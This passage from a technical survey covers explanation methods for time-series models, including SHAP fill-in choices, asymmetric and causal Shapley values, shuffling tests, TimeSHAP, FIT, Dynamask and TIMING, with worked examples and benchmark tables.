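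SHAP's marginal fill-in can produce impossible cases. If a window has 25 °C at 2 p.m. and 26 °C at 4 p.m., the value filled in for 3 p.m. may be −5 °C, taken from a January night. LIME's altered copies can also break the link between neighbouring values, as García-García and colleagues note. So the criticism about dependence between values applies to both methods as people usually run them.

Conditional fill-in is harder to compute because it requires estimating how every group of inputs depends on every other group. A program can fit a probability distribution to the training data and sample the missing inputs from it, given the known ones. It can also train a second model to predict the forecast from the known inputs alone, which works because the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the conditional average. Either way, errors in the estimate become errors in the scores,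 and the estimate is difficult for a window of several hundred cells.

### One forecast, three sets of scores

Whether marginal fill-in is a mistake depends on what the reader wants to know. Let *x₁* be yesterday's sales and *x₂* today's, both in standard deviations above normal. Yesterday's sales follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Today's depend on them:

$$x_2 = 0.8\,x_1 + e$$

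The noise *e* is independent of *x₁* and has variance 0.36, so *x₂* also has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The model forecasts that tomorrow's sales will equal today's and ignores yesterday's, so *f* = *x₂*. Yesterday's value was 2 and today's is 1, so the forecast is 1, compared with a base value of 0. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) analyse a model of this kind, which ignores one of two related inputs.

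Marginal and conditional fill-in differ only for the coalition in which yesterday's sales are known and today's are not. Marginal fill-in draws today's sales from all days, where the average is 0. Conditional fill-in draws them from days that followed a day with a value of 2, where the average is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

| Known inputs | Marginal forecast | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
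| Yesterday only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Today only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional fill-in, yesterday's sales add 1.6 if they come first and 0 if they come second, which averages to 0.8. Today's sales add 1 if they come first and −0.6 if they come second, which averages to 0.2. Time-ordered Shapley values keep only the order in which yesterday comes first.

| Version | Yesterday | Today | Question it answers |
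|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | Which of the numbers given to the model moved its output? |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.2 | How much does each value help someone to guess the forecast, averaged over both orders of learning them? |
| Time-ordered | 1.6 | −0.6 | How did the expected forecast change as each day's value came in? |

Each row adds up to the forecast of 1, and each is correct for the question it was computed to answer. In the time-ordered row, a forecast of 1.6 was likely after yesterday's excellent sales, and today's merely good sales lowered it by 0.6.

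The marginal row is the right one for faithfulness here. The model never uses yesterday's sales, so correcting yesterday's figure would not change the forecast. The conditional score of 0.8 describes a relationship in the data. Rudin's imitation model made the same kind of error when it credited race. Heskes and colleagues report a related argument by other researchers that someone who wants to explain the algorithm can set each of its inputs freely, however closely the real quantities depend on one another.

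Marginal scores become less trustworthy when a model behaves strangely outside its training data. Suppose a second model also repeats today's sales, but adds 10 whenever they exceed 0.8 times yesterday's sales by more than 2. This happens on about one in 2,300 real days, so the two models give practically identical forecasts in use. But marginal fill-in combines today's value of 1 with values for yesterday drawn from the whole history, and about 11% of those combinations trigger the jump. The marginal scores for yesterday and today change from 0 and 1 to about −0.5 and 1.5, while the conditional scores stay close to 0.8 and 0.2. A large neural network may well have many such quirks in unknown places.

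### Adding the days in order

Ordinary Shapley values average over every order in which the inputs can be added, and in half of those orders today's sales are added before yesterday's. With seven days of sales, only one of the 5,040 possible orders runs from the earliest day to the latest. SHAP therefore does ignore the direction of time, but this does not necessarily make its scores wrong, because all seven values are available when the model computes its forecast.

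Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user decide which orders count. Their formula gives each order *π* a weight *w*(*π*), and the weights sum to one:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[v(\text{inputs up to and including } i) - v(\text{inputs before } i)\big]$$

Equal weights on all orders of the inputs give the ordinary Shapley values, and putting all the weight on the order from earliest to latest gives the time-ordered ones. Efficiency, additivity and the dummy axiom hold for any choice of weights, so the scores still add up to the forecast minus the base value, but symmetry can fail. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is often unwelcome. When two inputs carry the same information because one fully determines the other, symmetry gives them equal scores even if the user knows which one is the cause.

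A time-ordered calculation also needs far fewer coalitions, because it starts with no steps and adds them one at a time. A window of 178 steps has 179 coalitions.

In the same paper's experiment on sequences, Frye and colleagues trained a recurrent network to classify one-second recordings of the brain's electrical activity by whether they showed an epileptic seizure. Each recording has 178 steps. Most seizures last at least 30 seconds, so a seizure fills either the whole recording or none of it. Averaged over many recordings, the ordinary Shapley values changed by less than a factor of ten from beginning to end, while the time-ordered values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps.

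When steps are redundant, the time-ordered calculation gives the credit to whichever comes first, so this result does not show that the network relied on the first 25 steps. If ten steps carried exactly the same information, the earliest would get all the credit. Frye and colleagues say that each recording is an arbitrary snapshot and that no part of it is systematically more informative than another. Starting from the last step would presumably have put the peak at the end of the recording.

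The comparison also changed the fill-in method along with the order, since the ordinary values used marginal fill-in and the time-ordered ones used conditional fill-in. In the shop's example, changing only the fill-in raises yesterday's score from 0 to 0.8, while changing only the order, with marginal fill-in, leaves the scores at 0 and 1. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the difference comes from respecting time order.

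Frye and colleagues also checked their time-ordered scores by training a separate classifier on the first *t* steps for each *t*. Each classifier's accuracy closely followed the running total of the scores up to *t*, so that total measures how much accuracy the first *t* steps make possible. This helps in deciding how long a recording has to be, but it describes the data more than what one trained network used.

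For forecasting, the best order for adding inputs depends on the decision. A shop that wants to cut its look-back window from 90 days to 30 would drop the oldest days, so it should add the latest day first, then see what the older ones contribute. Inputs known in advance are also hard to order. Next Saturday's promotion comes last by date, but the shop may have planned it before most of the sales in the window.

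### Order in time and cause

Time-ordered values are attractive because causes come before effects. But an earlier value need not be the cause of a later one. Heskes and colleagues propose causal Shapley values, which replace conditioning with intervention:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

The notation *do* means that someone sets the known inputs to their values by hand, and the other inputs change only if the known ones influence them. Suppose yesterday's customers recommend the shop to their friends, so that yesterday's sales influence today's. Setting yesterday's sales to 2 then raises today's average to 1.6, and the causal scores are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as the conditional ones.

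Suppose instead that a heatwave raised sales on both days and that yesterday's sales had no effect of their own. Setting yesterday's figure by hand would leave today's average at 0, and the causal scores would be 0 and 1. The data could look identical in both cases, so conditional and time-ordered values would be the same too. In the heatwave case, they would attribute the weather's effect to yesterday's sales.

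Heskes and colleagues also find that asymmetric values are unstable. They consider a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no inputs is "yes", and 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.5. When the output is 1, ordinary Shapley values split the 0.5 difference from the average equally, giving each input 0.25. If the user states that one input comes first, even though it has no influence on the other, the earlier input gets 0 and the later one gets 0.5, because knowing the earlier input alone does not help predict the output.

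The bias can thus go either way, because the earlier step gets the credit for redundant information and the later step gets the credit for a joint effect. In the shop's LIME example, putting last Saturday's sales first would change their contribution from +20 to +10 and the promotion's from +30 to +40.

Heskes and colleagues think that an asymmetric version of their causal values may be preferable when causes follow a clear order in time, since people tend to blame the root cause of a chain of events. The symmetric version, however, is much less sensitive to mistakes in the assumed causes.

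Their example with real data is a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values explained both days in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. Asymmetric values, with season placed before weather, put most of the weight on the time of year. Symmetric causal values credited both temperature and time of year. Marginal values are the closest to how the model used its inputs. The other two also reflect that 13 °C is mild for December and cool for early October, which a rental manager might find more useful.

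Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, find a further problem with Shapley values that depend on observed relationships. In their example, a doctor uses a blood glucose reading to judge whether a patient who has eaten breakfast has diabetes. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Under this formula, a reading of 130 implies a probability of diabetes of about 87% after a breakfast with 40 units of carbohydrates, but only about 21% after one with 60, because the larger breakfast explains more of the high reading. Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative score, and a careless reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

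Their remedy is to intervene on the other inputs and observe only the one that they want to score:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(S)\big]$$

*Y* is the true outcome and *X<sub>j</sub>* is the input. Setting glucose by hand cuts its link with breakfast and with diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. Martin and Haufe report that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still give breakfast a negative score. Asymmetric Shapley values can avoid the problem in this example if they explain the outcome instead of a model, but they become inconsistent when one variable acts through another.

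The −3 for last Saturday's promotion in the shop's attribution table fits the same pattern. The score is correct as a description of what the model did, and a zero would hide a step in the calculation. The cc-Shapley value instead shows whether the input is associated with the outcome in the real world. It also needs a known causal graph and two fitted models for every input and every coalition, and Martin and Haufe tested it only on data without a time dimension.

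### Testing whether the arrangement matters

LIME and SHAP replace values but never rearrange them, so they do not test whether a model relies on their order. A model that relies on order can get the same scores as one that does not. Suppose sales were 1 unit above normal on Friday and 2 above normal on Saturday, and LIME and SHAP replace values with 0. Model A adds the two numbers. Model B cubes Friday's number and adds Saturday's. Both forecast 3, and both get scores of +1 for Friday and +2 for Saturday. If the two days' sales were swapped, model A would still forecast 3 but model B would forecast 9.

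Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, present a method called TIME that tests for this directly. It describes a model's behaviour over a whole test set, not a single prediction, and it works as follows for each variable:

1. Replace the variable's whole series in each case with the series from another case, and measure how much the model's loss rises. If it does not rise significantly, the variable does not matter and the test stops.
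2. Search for the shortest stretch of time that holds nearly all of the effect. With one of their settings, the steps before the stretch and the steps after it may each account for less than 2.5% of the total.
3. Shuffle the variable's values within that stretch, keeping them in the same case, and measure the loss again. If it rises significantly, the model relies on their order.

A comparison with many random shuffles decides what counts as significant:

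$$\hat p = \frac{(\text{number of shuffles with a loss no higher than the original}) + 1}{(\text{number of shuffles}) + 1}$$

With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02. The method also corrects for the many tests that it runs.

Sood and Craven compared TIME with other methods on 100 artificial classification models for which they knew the relevant time steps. The other methods, which included LIME and SAGE, worked on flattened data. SAGE is a relative of SHAP that measures how much each input contributes to a model's accuracy.

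| Method | Relevant steps found | Reported steps that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| TIME | 92% | 5% |
| Shuffling single cells between cases | 82% | 18% |
| SAGE | 79% | 21% |
| LIME | 69% | 31% |

The test favoured TIME because each variable in the artificial data had a single unbroken stretch of relevant steps, which is the pattern TIME looks for. But the rival methods were given the correct number of relevant steps in advance. The results support looking for stretches when the relevant steps lie together.

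They also applied TIME to an LSTM that predicts from the first 48 hours in intensive care whether a patient will die in hospital. Of 76 variables, 31 mattered, almost always in the more recent hours, and the order of the values mattered for only some of those. An LSTM's state depends on order, but a trained LSTM does not necessarily rely on the order of any particular variable. Sood and Craven then trained a new network on just the selected variables and stretches of time. It scored 0.836 at ranking patients, compared with 0.838 for the original. Networks trained on random selections averaged 0.801.

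TIME has its own weaknesses. It needs regular series of equal length, assumes each variable has only one important stretch, and breaks the links between variables. Shuffling can also produce a sequence that could never occur, such as a temperature that jumps by 15 degrees and back within an hour. The loss may then rise partly because the sequence is unrealistic, a problem TIME shares with marginal fill-in.

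### Forecasters that ignore order

A forecaster may itself make little use of time order. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* tests this by randomly shuffling the 96 steps of the look-back window and measuring the squared error again. The table shows how much the error rose, averaged over horizons from 96 to 720 steps. Linear is the simplest model in the same family as DLinear, with one fixed weight per past value, and the other three models are Transformers.

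| Dataset | Linear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates (daily) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ETTh1 (transformer, hourly) | 81% | 73% | 57% | 2% |

The researchers emphasise the exchange-rate results and conclude that these Transformers preserve little of the time order. That conclusion holds less well for the ETTh1 data in the second row, where FEDformer and Autoformer depended heavily on order. Being insensitive to order did not help the Transformers on the exchange rates, where Linear had a lower error at every horizon with shuffled inputs than any Transformer had with intact ones.

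Informer seems to have learned very little from the input window on ETTh1, which probably explains why the window's order made little difference. Its error was about 0.97 at the shortest horizon and above 1 at the others, roughly what a model would get by always forecasting the average.

The same study swapped the first and second halves of the window. On ETTh1, this raised Linear's error by only 5%. Each half is 48 hours long, so the swap moved every value by exactly two days and preserved the daily cycle. On the exchange-rate data, where the latest value is the best guide to the next one, the swap raised Linear's error by 47%, more than random shuffling did.

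Newer forecasters react more strongly to shuffling. *tsGT* (2024) presents a general-purpose Transformer whose accuracy drops significantly when its input is shuffled. *From Images to Signals* (2025) tests vision models that process a series as a picture. It disturbs their input in four ways, including full shuffling, and concludes that they very probably use temporal patterns.

*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) tests three forecasters built around language models, and simplified versions with the language model removed or replaced. Shuffling the whole input window raised the error by 50–69% on ETTh1 and by 69–118% on weekly influenza data. Versions with and without a language model were about equally sensitive to shuffling, so the paper concludes that language models have no special ability to represent order. A later review, *The Illusion of Replacement*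 (2026), says that shuffling barely changes the predictions of such forecasters, which is hard to reconcile with these increases in error.

A shuffling test can remove information about when each value occurred and about which values were next to each other. *Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment* (2026) separates the two in an experiment outside forecasting, with networks that identify speech from brain scans. One of them, a plain network that reads all the scans in a window side by side, lost no accuracy when the researchers put the scans of every sample into the same new order and retrained it, because it only had to learn which column held which moment. When each sample had its own random order, the plain network's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points and a second network's fell by 18. The plain network's accuracy therefore depended on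 information about when each scan took place, but not on having scans from neighbouring moments next to each other in the input.

LIME and SHAP on a flattened window likewise distinguish values by when they occurred but don't account for which steps are neighbours. For a plain network of that kind, the explanation leaves out no information about time order that the network itself has.

Some forecasters are designed to work without consecutive time steps. *You May Not Need Order in Time Series Forecasting* (2019) proposes training Transformers on time steps drawn at random from the history, arguing that attention can still make reasonable predictions from them.

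If a model ignores order, an explanation that ignores order is faithful to it. FEDformer's exchange-rate forecasts were just as accurate after shuffling destroyed any trend in the inputs, so an explanation that stressed a recent upward trend might convince a currency trader without being faithful to the model. On ETTh1, the same architecture did rely on the order of the hours, so an explanation that left it out would be incomplete. A developer therefore has to test the particular trained model on shuffled inputs from the particular dataset before deciding whether its explanations need to show order.

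## Post-hoc methods designed for sequences

LIME and SHAP, when applied to a flattened window, usually insert fill-in values that don't fit their neighbours, average over every order of the days, and never test whether the arrangement of the values matters. Several researchers have proposed post-hoc methods to fix these faults, but none of the methods fixes all of them. Most of the tests used classifiers, so the evidence for forecasting is more limited than the number of methods suggests.

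### TimeSHAP and the model's memory

Engineers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, had trouble explaining the predictions of a recurrent network. The network processes a bank customer's logins, transactions and changes to account settings one event at a time, and at each transaction it estimates the probability that a thief has taken over the account. Earlier events affect this estimate only through the network's hidden state. If an analyst applies KernelSHAP to the current event, the method varies that event's features but keeps the hidden state fixed. It therefore attributes the whole prediction to the current event, even if the suspicious event happened last week.

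Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *TimeSHAP*, considered treating a recurrent network's hidden state as one extra input, but this would give a customer's entire past a single score. They instead altered the whole sequence and reran the network from the start. KernelSHAP can also score every past value in a flattened window, so for a forecaster with a fixed window, the main gain from TimeSHAP is having fewer inputs to score.

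TimeSHAP arranges the sequence as a table *X*, with a row for each variable and a column for each event. To score the events it switches whole columns off, and to score the variables it switches whole rows off:

$$h_{\text{events}}(z) = X D_z + B(I - D_z), \qquad h_{\text{variables}}(z) = D_z X + (I - D_z)B$$

The list *z* has a 1 for each column or row in the coalition and a 0 for the others. *D<sub>z</sub>* is a table with *z* along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *I* is a table of the same size with all ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *B* holds the fill-in values, each variable's average in the training data. For a shop with 10 variables and 90 days, the method gives 90 scores for days and 10 for variables instead of 900 for cells. The rest of KernelSHAP stays the same.

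Ninety days still have far too many coalitions, so TimeSHAP merges old events that barely matter. It starts at the latest event and moves backwards, splitting the sequence at each position into an older and a newer part. Two parts have only four coalitions. Suppose the network's output is 0.05 with neither part, 0.07 with the older part alone, 0.60 with the newer part alone and 0.61 with both. The older part adds 0.02 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, so its score is 0.015. This is below the tolerance of 0.025 that Bento and colleagues mostly used, so TimeSHAP stops here and treats all the older events as one input. One weakness is that two old events worth +0.10 and −0.09 would pass the test together because their effects nearly cancel.

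At the cell level, TimeSHAP scores only the cells where an important event and an important variable meet, and groups the rest. In an example with 60 events and 10 variables, two important events and three important variables reduce the 600 cells to 13 groups, which form 8,192 coalitions.

In 1,000 sequences that the network had flagged as fraud, pruning cut the median length from 138.5 events to 14, about 10%. The average fell from 182 to 33, and one sequence kept 1,130 events. The scores also became steadier, with their standard deviation over ten runs falling from 1.71 to 0.98 times their average, which is still a large spread. Bento and colleagues conclude from the small scores of the older events that a tenth of the sequence is enough to predict this kind of fraud, but they do not report how many frauds the network catches when it receives only the shortened sequences.

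On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the network's score and earlier events for the rest. In one case with a score of 0.84, the current transaction contributed 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48 and the transaction just before the current one contributed 0.24. Fraud analysts recognize the pattern of a settings change, a login and then a transaction from many stolen accounts, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful.

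The customer's age is a better check on TimeSHAP. It had one of the largest scores, and a later audit that did not depend on TimeSHAP found more false alarms for older customers. However, the false alarms could also have come from other inputs related to age.

TimeSHAP therefore includes past events in the explanation but leaves the other problems with time unsolved. It replaces an absent event with the average values of logins, transactions and settings changes, which resemble no real event. It averages over all orders in which the events could be added, so a later event can still count as known before an earlier one. It also never rearranges the events in the input sequence.

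### Time-consistent SHAP

Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, change the treatment of order. They object that SHAP treats a variable on Monday and the same variable on Tuesday as two different players. In their version, each variable is one player that takes part over time, and its credit arrives in instalments. The calculation has three steps:

1. Score each variable with its whole history switched on or off, as TimeSHAP does with rows.
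2. Keep the first day at its real values and score the variables again, switching only the remaining days. Repeat with the first two days fixed, then the first three, and so on.
3. Credit each day with the drop in the score when that day becomes fixed:

$$\beta(t,i) = \phi(t,i) - \phi(t+1,i)$$

Here *φ*(*t*, *i*) is the score of variable *i* when the days before *t* are fixed. If promotions score +12 over the whole window, +9 with the first day fixed and +4 with the first two days fixed, then promotions on the first day score 12 − 9 = +3 and those on the second day score 9 − 4 = +5. With 4 variables and 10 time steps, there are 160 possible coalitions, compared with about 1.1 trillion when each variable at each time step is a separate player.

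This answers the complaint about direction, because days become known only from earliest to latest. However, the method fills in unknown days with zeros, so a coalition may contain a series that suddenly drops to zero. Villani and colleagues suggest that their method may handle related time steps better, but say that this needs further analysis.

Villani and colleagues tested their method on an LSTM trained on one household's electricity readings, with a window of 10 steps. Its scores differed strikingly from those of a version of KernelSHAP, and the two methods generally disagreed about which predictions had the larger scores. They leave it to future work to determine which method is more faithful, so a shop has no reason yet to prefer the new scores.

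In the same paper, Villani and colleagues also address the complaint that successive forecasts get unconnected explanations. With a window of 10 steps, a reading appears in 10 successive windows and gets a score in each, so they add up its scores. In the household data, the totals for different rooms' meters rose as appliances in those rooms turned on or off. The sum would hide the influence of a reading that raised some forecasts and lowered others by the same amount.

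### FIT and the change since the last prediction

*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) starts from the complaint about impossible fill-in values. Its method, Feature Importance in Time (FIT), is for models that update a prediction at every time step. Under FIT, a new value is important if that value alone accounts for the change since the previous prediction.

FIT measures change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

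$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The score of a set of variables *S* at time *t* is the difference between two such divergences:

$$I(x_S, t) = \text{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \text{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

*X*<sub>0:*t*</sub> is all the data up to time *t*. The left-hand term is the full change in the prediction since the previous step. The right-hand term is the part of that change that remains unexplained when only the variables in *S* have been observed.

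Suppose a model estimates each day the probability that a product will sell out by Saturday. Yesterday the estimate was 0.2, and with all of today's data it is 0.6. The full change is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. To score today's sales, FIT must estimate the probability as if today's other data had not arrived. It uses a generator, a recurrent network trained on the same data to predict the next values from the history. The generator draws several sets of the missing values that are plausible given the history and today's sales. FIT runs the model on each set and averages the results. If three draws give 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, the average is 0.50. The table adds two other variables with invented results.

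| Only this value has arrived | Average probability | Unexplained change | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 0.5 | 0.02 | +0.36 |
| Till transactions | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Local holiday | 0.1 | 0.75 | −0.37 |

The holiday's negative score means that knowing the holiday alone moves the estimate further from 0.6, not simply that the holiday lowers the probability. If good deliveries had reduced the risk of selling out from 0.6 to 0.2, they would have a positive score. A manager therefore cannot interpret the sign of a FIT score like that of a SHAP value.

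FIT addresses more of the time-related problems than TimeSHAP does. Its fill-in values are consistent with recent history, it uses information in the order it arrived, and each score relates a prediction to the previous one. But with realistic fill-in values, as with conditional Shapley values, an input that the model ignores, such as till transactions, can get credit for the high sales that usually accompany it.

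FIT also scores a value only for its effect at the time it arrives. A promotion that changes the forecast five days later gets no score for that delayed effect, which Tonekaboni and colleagues leave for later work. The score requires a probability distribution, so it does not apply directly to a forecaster that outputs a single number. A shop with a quantile forecaster would have to turn the quantiles into a distribution and compare forecasts for the same Saturday.

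### What the FIT tests measured

Tonekaboni and colleagues made three artificial datasets with known relevant cells to test the scores. In the Spike data, three series run for 80 steps. The label changes to 1 at the first spike in one particular series, and that spike is the only relevant cell. In the State data, a hidden state switches back and forth and determines which variable sets the label. The relevant cells are that variable's values when the state changes. The Switch-Feature data are built similarly, with smoother series.

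The table gives two measures of how well each method ranked the cells. AUROC is the chance that a relevant cell scores higher than an irrelevant one, so random scores get about 0.5. AUPRC reflects how many of the highest-scored cells are relevant. Augmented occlusion replaces a value with values of the same variable from other cases, and GradSHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients.

| Method | Spike AUROC | Spike AUPRC | State AUROC | State AUPRC | Switch-Feature AUROC |
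|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.968 | 0.866 | 0.798 | 0.171 | 0.720 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.554 | 0.025 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.671 | 0.565 | 0.041 | 0.545 |
| GradSHAP | 0.933 | 0.516 | 0.486 | 0.024 | 0.506 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 0.010 | 0.482 | 0.027 | 0.529 |
| RETAIN | 0.249 | 0.001 | 0.510 | 0.031 | 0.521 |

LIME can have a high AUROC and a low AUPRC on the Spike data because relevant cells are so rare. A series has 3 × 80 = 240 cells, and at most one is relevant. If that cell ranked 19th, it would rank above 221 of the 239 others, which gives an AUROC of about 0.925. But 18 irrelevant cells would come before it, so only about 5% of the top 19 cells would be relevant. If the ranking covers the whole test set, series with no relevant cell add more false positives. Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that LIME misses the spikes because they are rare.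 AUPRC is the more useful measure for someone who looks at the top few cells.

On the State data, LIME and RETAIN did no better than random scores. RETAIN explains only its own predictions, so its result is for a different network from the one the other methods explained. FIT was clearly best, but its AUPRC was only 0.171, so most of its highest-scored cells were also irrelevant.

The definition of a relevant cell also favoured FIT. The label depends on one of the variables at every step, but only the moments of change counted as relevant, and FIT measures changes. Attention and gradient methods often found the right variable and kept giving it high scores for as long as the state lasted, which counted as an error.

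In real hospital data, no one knows which measurements a correct explanation should score highest. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore deleted the 50 highest-scored measurements of each patient whose predicted risk of death had changed sharply, and carried the previous measurement forward in their place. Deleting the measurements that FIT scored highest lowered the network's AUROC at predicting death by 0.133, compared with 0.087 for LIME and 0.065 for GradSHAP. Carrying a value forward erases the jump to a new value, so this test suits FIT as well. For predicting treatments such as ventilation, the drops were 0.072 for GradSHAP, 0.064 for LIME and 0.050 for FIT.

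### Segments and windows

Other researchers keep LIME or SHAP but replace cells with stretches of time. When LIME explains an image, it switches off patches of similar pixels, which people can recognise. A time series has no obvious patches, so *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) compares six ways of dividing one into segments for LIME. The simplest makes segments of equal length. The slope method measures how closely each stretch resembles its nearest match elsewhere in the series, and cuts where that resemblance changes sharply. The SAX method sorts the values into bands such as low, medium and high, and starts a new segment whenever the series enters another band.

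Schlegel and colleagues tested models that forecast Beijing air quality from 24 past steps and road traffic from 72. For each, they deleted the highest-scored values and divided the resulting change in error by the change caused by random deletions, so a result of 1 is no better than chance. Equal segments worked well on the short windows and slope segments on the long ones. For traffic, slope segments scored 3.39 with a convolutional network, 9.29 with an LSTM and 0.18 with a plain network, whose forecasts were far worse than the others'. The measure ignores the direction of the change, so a deletion that greatly improved the forecast would also count as a success. They call the results preliminary.

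*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to Shapley values for classifiers. On series with 120 hourly steps, merging every 10 neighbouring steps cut the computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP. The paper also proposes windows of varying length, to explain the important hours in more detail.

The best test of windows in forecasting is in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026), which trains a Transformer to forecast a week of artificial data with known daily, weekly and holiday effects. Its variant of WindowSHAP uses one window for each of the past seven days and one for each additional variable.

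| Method | Time per explanation | Average error against the known scores |
|---|---|---|
| WindowSHAP variant | 8 seconds | 0.049 |
| PermutationSHAP | 1,124 seconds | 0.056 |
| KernelSHAP | 252 seconds | 0.063 |

PermutationSHAP is the version of SHAP that samples random orderings of the inputs. Using windows was faster and slightly more accurate here because the sampling had far fewer inputs to cover. The error is measured against known scores from the process that generated the data, so some of it may come from the Transformer rather than the explanation.

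Grouping time steps into windows partly solves the problem of impossible values. The WindowSHAP variant fills in a whole day from another case, which keeps that day's shape but can still put a January day between two days in July. Windows also don't solve the problem of time direction, since they can enter in any order. When an evaluation needs a score for every step, *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) divides each segment's score by its length, so each day in a four-day segment with a score of +12 gets +3. This preserves the segment's total but assumes that every step contributed equally.

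### Dynamask

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) gives the example of a model that recommends selling a security just after its price has peaked. The model needs three consecutive prices to recognise a peak, and a method that treats those prices as unrelated columns loses this context. The paper's method, Dynamask, replaces a value with an average of its neighbours in time, which flattens a peak while keeping the value within the usual range of prices.

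A mask assigns each cell a number *m* between 0 and 1, and the altered value is

$$m\,x + (1-m)\,\mu$$

in which *μ* is the average over nearby time steps. For forecasting, Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest an average over only the current and past steps. If a shop sold 100 units last Saturday, the average for that week was 60 and *m* is 0.25, the altered value is 70.

The program then searches for a mask that changes the forecast as little as possible while keeping only a chosen share of the cells. For a share of 10% and 900 cells, it pushes about 90 of the mask's numbers towards 1 and the rest towards 0. An optional penalty discourages jumps in these numbers from one time step to the next, so that important cells form continuous stretches. The search uses the model's gradients, so the user needs more than its outputs.

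One test was a regression with known answers, using 50 variables and 50 time steps. Dynamask, integrated gradients, two occlusion methods and a Shapley method all had a precision of 0.99 or 1.00. Dynamask had much higher recall, at 0.58 when few variables mattered, against 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. But this recall measure averages over all cut-offs, so it favours a method that pushes the scores of important cells close to 1. The near-perfect precision of every method suggests they all ranked the cells about equally well.

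Dynamask does not test whether the order of the values matters. It can also miss values the model relies on, because it replaces them with an average of their neighbours. If a temperature rises slowly and steadily, that average is almost the same as the real value, so replacing one reading hardly changes the forecast, even if the model relies on temperature. The mask has no sign, so a shop would learn that last Saturday mattered but not whether it raised the forecast.

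### TIMING

Integrated gradients, the default method in Nixtla's guide, scales all values together along its path from a blank input to the real one. Sales of 100, 50 and 40 become 50, 25 and 20 halfway along, keeping the same proportions. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) objects that the method therefore never shows what happens when the relations between time steps break down. The scaled-down series may also be unlike anything in the training data.

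TIMING holds some stretches of the series at their real values and scales only the others. In the example, the halfway point might be 50, 50 and 40. The score of variable *d* at time *t* averages over many random choices of stretches:

$$\text{TIMING}_{t,d}(x) = \mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\, x_{t,d}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\alpha (M \odot x) + (1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha \;\middle|\; M_{t,d}=1 \right]$$

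*M* is 1 for the cells that the path scales and 0 for those it holds fixed, and *α* runs from 0 to 1. The program draws a new *M* at each point along the path instead of computing a full path for every *M*, which cuts the time to 0.04 seconds per case. Unlike those from ordinary integrated gradients, the scores need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value.

Jang and colleagues also criticise the usual test of explanations, which deletes the top-ranked cells all at once. Suppose deleting one cell lowers a probability from 0.50 to 0.20, and then deleting another raises it to 0.45. Deleting both at once changes the probability by only 0.05, so the cells seem to matter little. Jang and colleagues instead propose cumulative prediction difference, which deletes the cells one after another and adds up the size of each change, here 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55.

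The choice of measure changes the ranking. For predictions of death in intensive care, when the top 50 cells were deleted one by one, TIMING scored 0.366, plain integrated gradients 0.342, LIME 0.071, Dynamask 0.052 and FIT 0.015. When 20% of the cells were deleted at once, Extrmask, a learned-mask method, came first by a wide margin, with a comprehensiveness of 0.234 against 0.004 for TIMING.

The evidence that holding stretches of time helps is more modest. Holding random single cells gave 0.350 to 0.354, between plain integrated gradients and TIMING, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.02. The gain over plain integrated gradients was larger on some other datasets, including a doubling on boiler sensor data. All the tests used classifiers.

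The State data show how much such comparisons depend on the set-up. Three papers used versions of this dataset, and the columns below use different measures, so only the order within each column can be compared.

| Method | Tonekaboni and colleagues, AUROC | Crabbé and van der Schaar, precision | Jang and colleagues, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.798 | 0.44 | 0.483 |
| Dynamask | not tested | 0.88 | 0.335 |
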